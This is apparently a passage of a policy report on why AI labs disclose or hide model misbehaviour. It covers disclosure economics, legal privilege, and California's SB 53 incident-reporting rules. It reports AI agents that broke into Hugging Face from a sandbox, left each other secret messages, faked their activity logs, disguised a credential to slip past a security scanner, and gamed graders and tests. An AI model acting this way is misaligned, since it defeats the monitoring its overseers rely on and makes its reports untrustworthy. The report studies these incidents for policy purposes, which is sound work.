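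There is also no public figure for how many contracts labs lost because of the disclosures. A business that dislikes what it reads about OpenAI's agents can buy from Anthropic, Google or Meta, but all of them had incidents in the same year. When several labs disclose around the same time, customers have less reason to punish any one of them. This helps labs that disclose after their rivals more than it helps the first lab to disclose.

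Some costs are easier to count, though they come mostly from the misbehavior and from investigating it. Infobae reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, at more than $500,000 a day, and expected the work to last for months. Three months at that rate would cost at least $45 million. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, which may have been far more expensive if it delayed a product. A lab that never searched its logs would avoid the cost of the search, so labs have a financial reason not to look even if nobody punishes disclosure.

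The penalties in California could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than OpenAI was spending on its search every day. But in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court counted misleading communications individually and upheld about $302 million in penalties. If a court counted OpenAI's safety promises the same way, the total could be very large, and the penalties would be for the company's reassurances rather than its admissions. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

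The injunction Florida requested would worry an investor more. A company that can't develop new models without outside approval could lose its position to rivals within months. No ruling on the request had become public by late November, so investors still faced only a possible loss.

### What a lab gains by being open

A lab that discloses an incident gets free help investigating it. Arnold and Llerena observe that within days of OpenAI's announcement, outside experts were analyzing the break-in and asking useful questions, and that many of the questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. The pair expected this to make the later investigation much better. If a company keeps its logs private, only its own staff can notice mistakes, and OpenAI's staff missed several in the spring and summer of 2026.

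Candor can also improve a lab's reputation among people who follow the subject closely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades labs on safety, based partly on what they publish. Its summer 2025 index ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind, partly because OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI still got only a C, and Anthropic, which ranked first, got a C+.

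Officials seem to give a lab even less credit for disclosing. When California subpoenaed OpenAI, a spokesman pointed out that the company had notified the affected organizations and published its findings, and when Florida asked for an injunction, he cited the training pause, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reported. Neither attorney general appears to have softened his position. OpenAI might have been treated worse if it had done none of these things, but its managers can't observe any lawsuits they avoided.

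Openness may give a lab more influence over new rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, saying the bill would formalize practices that it and many other labs already followed. When a voluntary practice becomes law, the labs that already follow it have little to change, and their rivals lose the advantage of doing less. OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, but Mission Local reports that after the summer's attack they called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Lawmakers have more reason to listen to a company that has described its own accident in detail, though once the accident was public, the company would have had to say something about regulation anyway.

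Of the possible rewards for disclosure, recruitment has the most suggestive figures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks where engineers work, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, made that move in 2024 after complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products. People who care about safety probably prefer a lab that lets them publish. But engineers also move for pay, products and colleagues, and SignalFire's figures don't separate these reasons from a preference for labs that disclose more.

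Disclosure doesn't guarantee employees' loyalty, either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". In the previous six weeks, Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins and a long list of training problems. An employee may admire a company for admitting such things and still leave because they happened.

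### The suspicion that alarm is advertising

Critics have complained since at least February 2019 that a company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful. That month, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of hype. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

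In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules in a company's own favor, in this case allegedly by frightening lawmakers into passing laws that small competitors can't afford to obey. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also noted that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. His reply answers the charge about startups fairly well, but not the simpler suspicion that frightening stories help sell Claude.

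Amodei responded to that suspicion the next month on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. He compared silence about known dangers to the conduct of tobacco and opioid companies. He also said that people can already verify some of what Anthropic reports about its models, while other warnings depend on the future and may turn out to be wrong. It is therefore useful to ask whether outsiders can check a given disclosure. Browne could check the reporting behavior with SnitchBench, but outsiders can't check a rate from a training run when the lab keeps the logs private.

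Officials have made a similar criticism. In California's complaint, Bonta wrote that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the company had simply tested dangerous models in a badly secured environment. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what "highly capable AI agents" could now do, which makes the product sound impressive and the accident sound like a problem for the whole world. Bird had accused OpenAI of downplaying the same attack, so it is hard to see what tone would have satisfied both attorneys general.

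Much of what the labs disclosed in 2026 would make bad advertising, however. OpenAI disclosed that its leaders had misunderstood a warning, and Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had dismissed correct alerts. Neither disclosure gives customers a reason to pay more. The reporting behavior in Opus 4 was also alarming, and it led developers to threaten to stop using the product.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosures gives slightly more support to critics who see them as marketing. Anthropic took days to announce break-ins that showed its models' hacking ability, but months to describe the notes to "the reviewer", which mainly showed that its training had gone wrong. Marketing could explain the difference, but so could the need to warn the victims of the break-ins.

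## Do these costs actually keep companies silent?

Lawsuits, investigations and bad headlines give a lab reasons to keep its training records private, but if it says nothing about its models cheating, outsiders may suspect it is hiding something. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion would lead nearly every company to disclose.

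### When silence gives a company away

Suppose every lab knows how often its model cheated in training, and the rates are spread evenly from 0% to 12%. A lab can publish its rate or withhold it, but it can't lie. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 6%, so every lab with a lower rate gains by publishing. Once those labs have published, outsiders know the silent ones have rates between 6% and 12%, and they raise their guess to 9%. Labs between 6% and 9% now publish as well, the guess rises to 10.5%, and the process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a lab at 12% has nothing to gain.

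It depends on demanding conditions. Publishing has to be free, and outsiders have to be able to trust the figure, know that the lab has one, and draw the right conclusion when the lab says nothing.

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed that a company with bad news can be better off staying silent if outsiders can't tell whether it has any news. Suppose 75 of 100 labs have measured their cheating rates. The 25 labs with measured rates above 8% stay silent, and their average is 10%. The 25 that never measured are silent too, and their average is 6%. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume every silent lab has a rate of 8%, the average across all 50. A lab at 10% is then better off silent and a lab at 7% is better off publishing, so neither has a reason to change.

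AI labs are in much the same position. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed one model's tendency to cheat only late in training, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluations afterwards. If a lab says nothing about cheating, it may have found none, never looked, or hidden what it found. Routine reporting makes a claim of ignorance less believable. Anthropic has published the rate at which Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in training, so if Anthropic's next system card had no such figure, readers would know the company could have measured it.

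Unraveling also stops early if disclosure itself harms the lab, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. Suppose all 100 labs have measured their rates, but publishing does a lab as much damage as being thought to cheat two percentage points more often. Labs above 8% again stay silent, and outsiders correctly guess that the silent labs average 10%. A lab at 9% stays silent because publishing would hurt it as much as being thought to cheat 11% of the time, while silence leads outsiders to assume only 10%.

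People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In an experiment that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a partner, who then had to guess it. Players earned more when the guess was high, so those with low numbers often hid them. The partners should have taken silence to mean a very low number, but on average they guessed too high.

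### A rule for a single disclosure

A manager who has just read an embarrassing training log has a narrower decision to make. Let D be the cost of disclosing it, B the benefit of disclosing it, q the chance that the facts will come out anyway, and S the extra cost of having hidden them. Disclosing costs D − B. Staying silent costs nothing if the facts never emerge, but if they do, the company pays D and S together. A company that cares only about its expected costs should therefore disclose if

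D − B < q(D + S).

Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that D = 100, B = 10 and S = 150. Disclosure costs 90 and silence costs 250q, so silence is cheaper while q is below 90/250, or 0.36. If the manager thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of exposure, silence has an expected cost of 25 and looks much cheaper than disclosure. At one in two, silence costs 125, and the company should publish.

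| Situation | D | B | S | Silence is cheaper while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 10 | 150 | 0.36 |
| Openness earns the lab more trust | 100 | 40 | 150 | 0.24 |
| People mind the concealment less | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.60 |
| A minor finding | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |

The minor finding is probably the most realistic case for training. Publishing it would cost the lab very little, but silence is cheaper unless the chance of exposure, q, is at least one in five. When misbehavior stays inside training, no victim can report it, so exposure depends on a leak, an investigation or a lawsuit over something else. If q is close to zero, the lab will publish only if B is larger than D, and a few days of an engineer's time may be enough to stop it from publishing. So a lab's silence about a training log is weak evidence that it fears a large lawsuit.

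B also counts only what the lab itself gains. If a lab explains how a badly designed task taught its model to cheat, its rivals can avoid the same mistake, but they won't pay the lab for the advice. Such shared benefits can be large. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, credits a project that pooled data on medical malpractice claims with helping to sharply reduce deaths. Any one contributor would have received only a small part of that benefit.

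The rule treats the facts as fixed, but a company can lower q by leaving less for anyone to find. It can decline to investigate, or investigate and write nothing down. The best evidence that companies do this comes from data breaches.

### Data breaches without written reports

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how companies respond after hackers get in. It draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others in the field. Most participants who commented on a summary of the findings agreed with it.

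A hacked company often calls a lawyer first. The lawyer hires the technical investigators, hoping that legal privilege will keep their work out of a later lawsuit. None of the 23 lawyers in one study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

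Many of the lawyers blamed court rulings from 2020, especially one that made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on its data breach. The judge in that case noted that the bank had shared the report with technical staff and managers, and had a contract with the security firm before the breach. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. Since the ruling, another lawyer had told investigators not to write reports and had received none.

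These accounts tie a change in behavior to a particular ruling, which makes them much better evidence than general complaints about cautious lawyers. They are still recollections, and Schwarcz and colleagues accept that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. The researchers also sought out law firms that insurers recommend, and lawyers who depended on insurers for work were especially likely to discourage reports. Some interviewees suspected those lawyers of exaggerating the importance of privilege to keep control of the work.

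The worst failures were often the least documented. Lawyers were more willing to allow a written report when a company had good defenses and hackers got in anyway. Some preferred to hear very bad findings aloud. Some also objected to written recommendations, because a client that adopted three out of nine would look negligent if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack.

Investigators thought this made companies less safe. One said it was impractical to read aloud the 7,000 network addresses a client needed to block. Engineers also lost a document they could have shown their managers when asking for money to fix a weakness. Many of the lawyers said a spoken briefing was enough, but several other lawyers disagreed.

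Legal fear had much less effect on security work done before a breach. Most interviewees thought the risk of creating evidence rarely stopped companies from testing their defenses, because the tests were so useful. But lawyers toned down some results, and one asked a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft.

Engineers need a training log whether or not anyone sues, so it is more like this earlier work. A lab's review of what went wrong is more like a breach investigation, so legal caution is more likely to remove detail from the review than from the log. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because it was detailed and acknowledged that the company's own leaders had misunderstood a warning. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and state officials had already demanded records, so OpenAI had much less to gain from silence than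 a company whose breach is still secret.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced a similar problem with research it chose to do. More than a decade ago, it hired social scientists to study how its services affected people. Some of their work later became evidence in lawsuits accusing the company of harming teenagers.

The District of Columbia filed one of those suits in 2023. During discovery, its lawyers came across four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed legal advice about their work. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits. Meta said the documents were privileged and demanded them back.

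Judge Yvonne Williams read them in private and ruled against Meta in October 2025. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes what the researchers wrote. In two of the documents, they relayed advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content teenagers saw.

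Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, a fraud or, in her court, certain other serious misconduct. She found only probable cause, and said she was not deciding whether Meta had actually used the advice for misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

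Two California courts considered the same four documents and came to the opposite conclusion. The federal court's decision, reported in January in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026), depended on whether Meta had lost any evidence. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that the judge would have refused to protect advice to destroy documents or alter them irreversibly. But Meta had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, and in two of the documents the researchers had only discussed a change they didn't make. The judge ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions and let it keep the legal advice secret.

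A state court in Los Angeles went further, holding that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it, so long as the company doesn't destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the ruling in support of Meta. The business groups asked the District's appeals court to overturn Williams's order, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported that the court refused in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error. That test is demanding, so the refusal doesn't mean the appeals judges would have ruled as she did.

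The courts disagreed about whether the advice was privileged, but the documents leave little doubt that lawyers tried to influence what Meta's researchers studied or wrote. This is unusually direct evidence that fear of liability can affect a company's research. If other courts follow the Los Angeles ruling, a lab's lawyers could advise it in confidence not to publish a study of its training logs, and outsiders would not learn why the study didn't appear.

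### What the jurors saw

Meta lost two trials in one week in March 2026. A New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in civil penalties after finding that Meta had misled teenagers about the safety of its social networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial*. A Los Angeles jury then ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

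The jurors saw a lot of Meta's own research. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* mentions surveys in which many teenage Instagram users reported unwanted sexual advances, and a study suggesting that people who used Facebook less became less depressed and anxious. Meta later halted that study. The Los Angeles jurors asked to see internal Meta documents during deliberations, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit*, so they evidently thought the documents mattered.

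It is harder to say how much the research contributed to the verdicts. The Los Angeles jury also saw documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and others described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform. Those documents would have hurt Meta even without the research. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Currier, 2026) quotes a CNBC report in which Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both trials, said the damning findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself in public. If he is right, Meta's own public reassurances also hurt its case.

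By September, Meta had agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states, according to Law360's *In re* summary of the federal litigation. Nobody can say what share of that sum came from concealment rather than the harm itself. But the rule's q was clearly high for Meta. The whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021, and the lawsuits brought out much more.

A manager at another company could learn from this to publish bad findings early, before a plaintiff's lawyer can present them as a secret, or to stop doing the research. Boland said Meta's researchers no longer seem to have the freedom they once had, and TechDefused reports that some technology companies have cut safety research teams and restricted access for outside academics. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to those cuts, but so may ordinary cost-cutting.

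An AI lab could easily stop studying its training logs, though it couldn't give up the logs themselves as easily as Meta could give up surveying teenagers. OpenAI's finding that its model increasingly reasoned about graders and oversight exists only because researchers chose to go back through saved versions of the model and count. If labs respond to liability as Meta's lawyers did, they will probably cut this kind of optional study first. Most training research faces less legal pressure than Meta's did, because Meta was already defending lawsuits over the harm its researchers were studying. OpenAI has been in a position similar to Meta's since the summer of 2026.

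### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

The best evidence that candor can benefit an organization comes from medicine, where doctors have long feared that admitting an error invites a lawsuit. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared claims from before and after the change, covering 1995 to 2007, in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*.

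New claims fell about 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell about 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. The hospitals' median time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and their monthly liability costs fell by more than half. If disclosure mainly alerted people who would otherwise never have complained, claims should have risen.

The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the study's later years, so it can't show that the program caused the whole decline. The Hospitalist cites a comparison with 20 insurers of doctors, which suggests that Michigan's hospitals resolved claims faster and cut costs more than their peers. Kachalia and colleagues, quoted in HealthLeaders, concluded only that a hospital can run such a program "without increasing liability claims and costs".

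In a stronger test published in 2018, Kachalia and other researchers compared Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar program with hospitals that did not. Some adopters did better on new claims or legal costs, and the program didn't make liability worse. These results are less impressive than the Michigan figures but more believable, because the comparison allows for changes that affected every hospital.

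Studies of apology laws are less encouraging. Most US states have a law that stops patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, although many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found in 2011 that the laws seemed to speed up settlements and reduce payments, especially for severe injuries. But in 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied eight years of an insurer's records, covering 90% of US doctors in one specialty. They reported that apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, and made little difference for surgeons.

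McMichael and his coauthors suggest that an apology can tell a patient about a mistake the patient hadn't noticed. The patient can't quote the apology in court but can look for other evidence. Surgical patients are more likely to know already that something went wrong, which may be why the laws had no such effect on surgeons. The laws only protect an apology, while the Michigan hospitals also investigated the error and offered to pay for it, so the two sets of results are compatible. Disclosure seems to lower legal costs when it comes with compensation, and it may raise them when it only informs people that they have a claim.

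When a lab's agents break into another company's systems, the lab can copy Michigan's approach by telling the victim, helping repair the damage and offering to pay. OpenAI's experience suggests that this would not be enough to prevent action by others. Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue, but a nonprofit and several state attorneys general took action anyway. A hospital can usually settle an error privately with one family, whereas a lab's published account of a break-in informs every official and activist who reads it.

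The comparison with hospitals doesn't hold for misbehavior that occurred only in training, because the lab has nobody to compensate. It therefore can't earn the goodwill that seems to have kept Michigan's patients out of court. The apology studies may be a better guide, because a lab that publishes its logs is mostly telling strangers about something they would never have discovered.

### How to look for the effect inside an AI lab

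All of this evidence comes from other industries, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how fear of legal consequences affects disclosure inside an AI lab. The delays of 2026 fit the rule fairly well, because labs took longest to describe known misbehavior when it had no victims, but a lack of urgency could also explain those delays.

A researcher would need a list of everything a lab had found, including the findings it never published. They could then compare how often labs withheld two kinds of findings: attempts to get past network restrictions and tampering with the tests that grade code. Both reveal something about how a lab trains its models, so a lab worried about competitors should be equally reluctant to publish either. But only the attempts to get past restrictions would be strong evidence in a lawsuit over a break-in. If labs withheld those more often, even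 when the findings were otherwise similar, legal fear would be a likely explanation.

A researcher could also compare the number of written concerns before and after August 2026. If Alabama's demand for the names of OpenAI staff who had raised concerns frightened employees, that number should have fallen, much as the number of breach reports did after the Capital One ruling. The researcher would have to allow for staff having more to be concerned about that summer. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives outsiders the kind of access this comparison would require, at least for a few weeks.

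## What must be reported under California's SB 53 and similar state laws?

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the state, which leaves them less discretion over what to disclose. But the law covers very few events, and a model cheating on its training tasks will almost never be one of them.

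### Who has to report, and what

The duty applies to every "frontier developer", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with further duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn far more than that.

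Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
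- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer:** a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

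A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

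Misbehavior in training rarely injures anyone, so in practice a lab would have to report it only if it counts as deception. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists late changes that lawmakers made to the bill to satisfy opponents. One change narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

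### What a report contains and who sees it

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's analysis, the developer would still have to report it to the emergency office within the 15 days.

The law doesn't define "discovering", which matters when one team sees a problem and the company's leaders don't understand it. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw the message board that agents had built during training. If the message board had been a reportable incident, and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the deadline would have passed around June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

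The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer doesn't have to attach transcripts or a training log. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but isn't required to.

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. But the exemption doesn't create a legal privilege, and nothing in SB 53 prevents a plaintiff from seeking a report in discovery.

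Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary, without company names, of the incidents it has reviewed. The first one may be the earliest official evidence of whether labs report anything. At an August 2026 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

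The penalties are modest: the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. An earlier version allowed $10 million. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

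### Duties that don't depend on an incident

Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to the committee's analysis, this requirement is particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

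The state could learn more about unreleased models from these summaries than from incident reports, but the rule has gaps. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so a lab could argue that a training run is development rather than use. The law also sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. The bill originally required labs to publish this material, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

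A large developer must also publish two kinds of documents. One is a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The other is a report on each new model that summarizes the risk assessments, which the company can include in the model's system card. Neither has to mention ordinary reward hacking. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from both, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

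A large developer must also follow its own framework, and this duty may affect training more than the incident rule does. The framework has to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. If a lab's framework promised to monitor training runs and the lab didn't do it, the lab would break the law even if nothing went wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had broken its safety commitments by launching GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone could make a similar complaint about training. However, each lab writes its own framework, so a cautious lab can promise less.

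SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about how they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a mistake like Anthropic's in July, when it was too confident about what its models had believed. The ban does little to stop a lab from keeping a training log private if it makes no claims about it.

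### Whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits a lab from retaliating against an employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about something the lab won't report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same protection covers reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague who has the job of investigating such problems and the authority to do so, but not reports to a journalist.

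If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

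But these rules protect only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds coding tasks for reinforcement learning might not qualify, even though they may be the first to see a model cheat. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Lawmakers also removed contractors from coverage, according to the committee's analysis.

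California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. It gives less protection to employees who report a model's misbehavior that is alarming but legal to keep secret, which includes most misbehavior seen in training.

### Does an unfinished model count?

All four kinds of incident involve a frontier model, which SB 53 defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model can apparently qualify before its training ends, because the law's definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power. A lab could argue from the words "was trained" that a model halfway through training isn't yet a frontier model.

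Both interpretations will often give the same result for a model in reinforcement learning, because the total includes the original training run as well as any reinforcement learning that follows. If a lab uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model on text, the model has crossed the threshold before reinforcement learning starts, so it counts on either interpretation. If the first stage used 0.7 × 10^26 and reinforcement learning will add 0.6 × 10^26, the strict interpretation makes it a frontier model only halfway through the second stage. The lab might then have to report deceptive behavior from the last week of training but not the same behavior from the first week. Outsiders usually can't check, because labs rarely publish these totals.

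Keeping a model unreleased doesn't by itself exempt a lab from reporting incidents. The reporting rule doesn't mention release, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. A lab's best counterargument is that the Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but findings carry less weight than the rules.

### Testing for deception

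An incident must meet several conditions to count as deception under SB 53. One is that the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, but the law doesn't define "deceptive". Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. For example, a model that openly breaks out of its sandbox has defeated a control without obviously deceiving anyone.

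The model must also use the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that copies a published answer and presents it as its own work may be deceiving the grader, but a grader that scores coding exercises isn't clearly a control. OpenAI's long-running model, which disguised an access credential to get it past a security scanner, fits this requirement better.

The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so if researchers test whether a model will lie to its overseers and the model lies, they don't have to report it. Ordinary training isn't plainly excluded, because its purpose is to teach the model to do tasks, not to provoke deception. Nor is an evaluation of some other ability, such as writing code.

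The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, or by how much. For example, suppose an incident leads a lab to raise its estimate of the yearly chance that its models cause a billion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.4%. The estimate has quadrupled, but it has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and either measure could be the right one. A lab could also argue that the incident revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it.

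No court is known to have interpreted the definition, so the answers below are interpretations of its text. They assume the model counts as a frontier model.

| Case | Deceives the developer? | Subverts controls or monitoring? | Outside an excluded evaluation? | Shows materially increased catastrophic risk? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model games its tests in training | Usually not, if it cheats openly | Probably not | Yes | Almost never | No |
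| A model games its tests in training and hides it | Yes | Only if it hides the cheating from a monitor | Yes | Rarely | Probably not |
| A model interferes with monitoring during training | Yes, if it does so covertly | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the model is also capable of serious harm | Arguable |
| An agent in a training run reaches an outside system | Only if it disguises what it is doing | Yes, if the lab had blocked access | Yes | Depends on the system and what the agent does there | Unclear |
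| Agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Arguably | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Disputed |

The case for reporting misbehavior confined to training is strongest when a capable model secretly interferes with its monitoring, because the lab relies on that monitoring to catch other misbehavior. Even then, the lab decides whether the risk has materially increased. If it decides the risk hasn't, outsiders probably won't learn that the question came up.

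### The disagreement over Hugging Face

The emergency office says OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the office's homeland security division, told the Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but neither remark shows which condition the break-in failed to meet.

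KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law did not apply because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, because OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack assigned targets, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI and escape. KQED also omits the law's deception category, describing the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

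Arnold and Llerena checked each condition in July and concluded the answer was unclear. They thought the exclusion arguably didn't apply. They were less sure about deception, because nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

More evidence appeared on August 26, sixteen days after Snow spoke. According to Mission Local, METR's report described agents that left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log closely resembles deceiving a monitor. OpenAI could reply that the agents' behavior was mainly aimed at fooling the test's automatic scorer, as METR and Redwood concluded, and that the scorer isn't part of OpenAI's monitoring.

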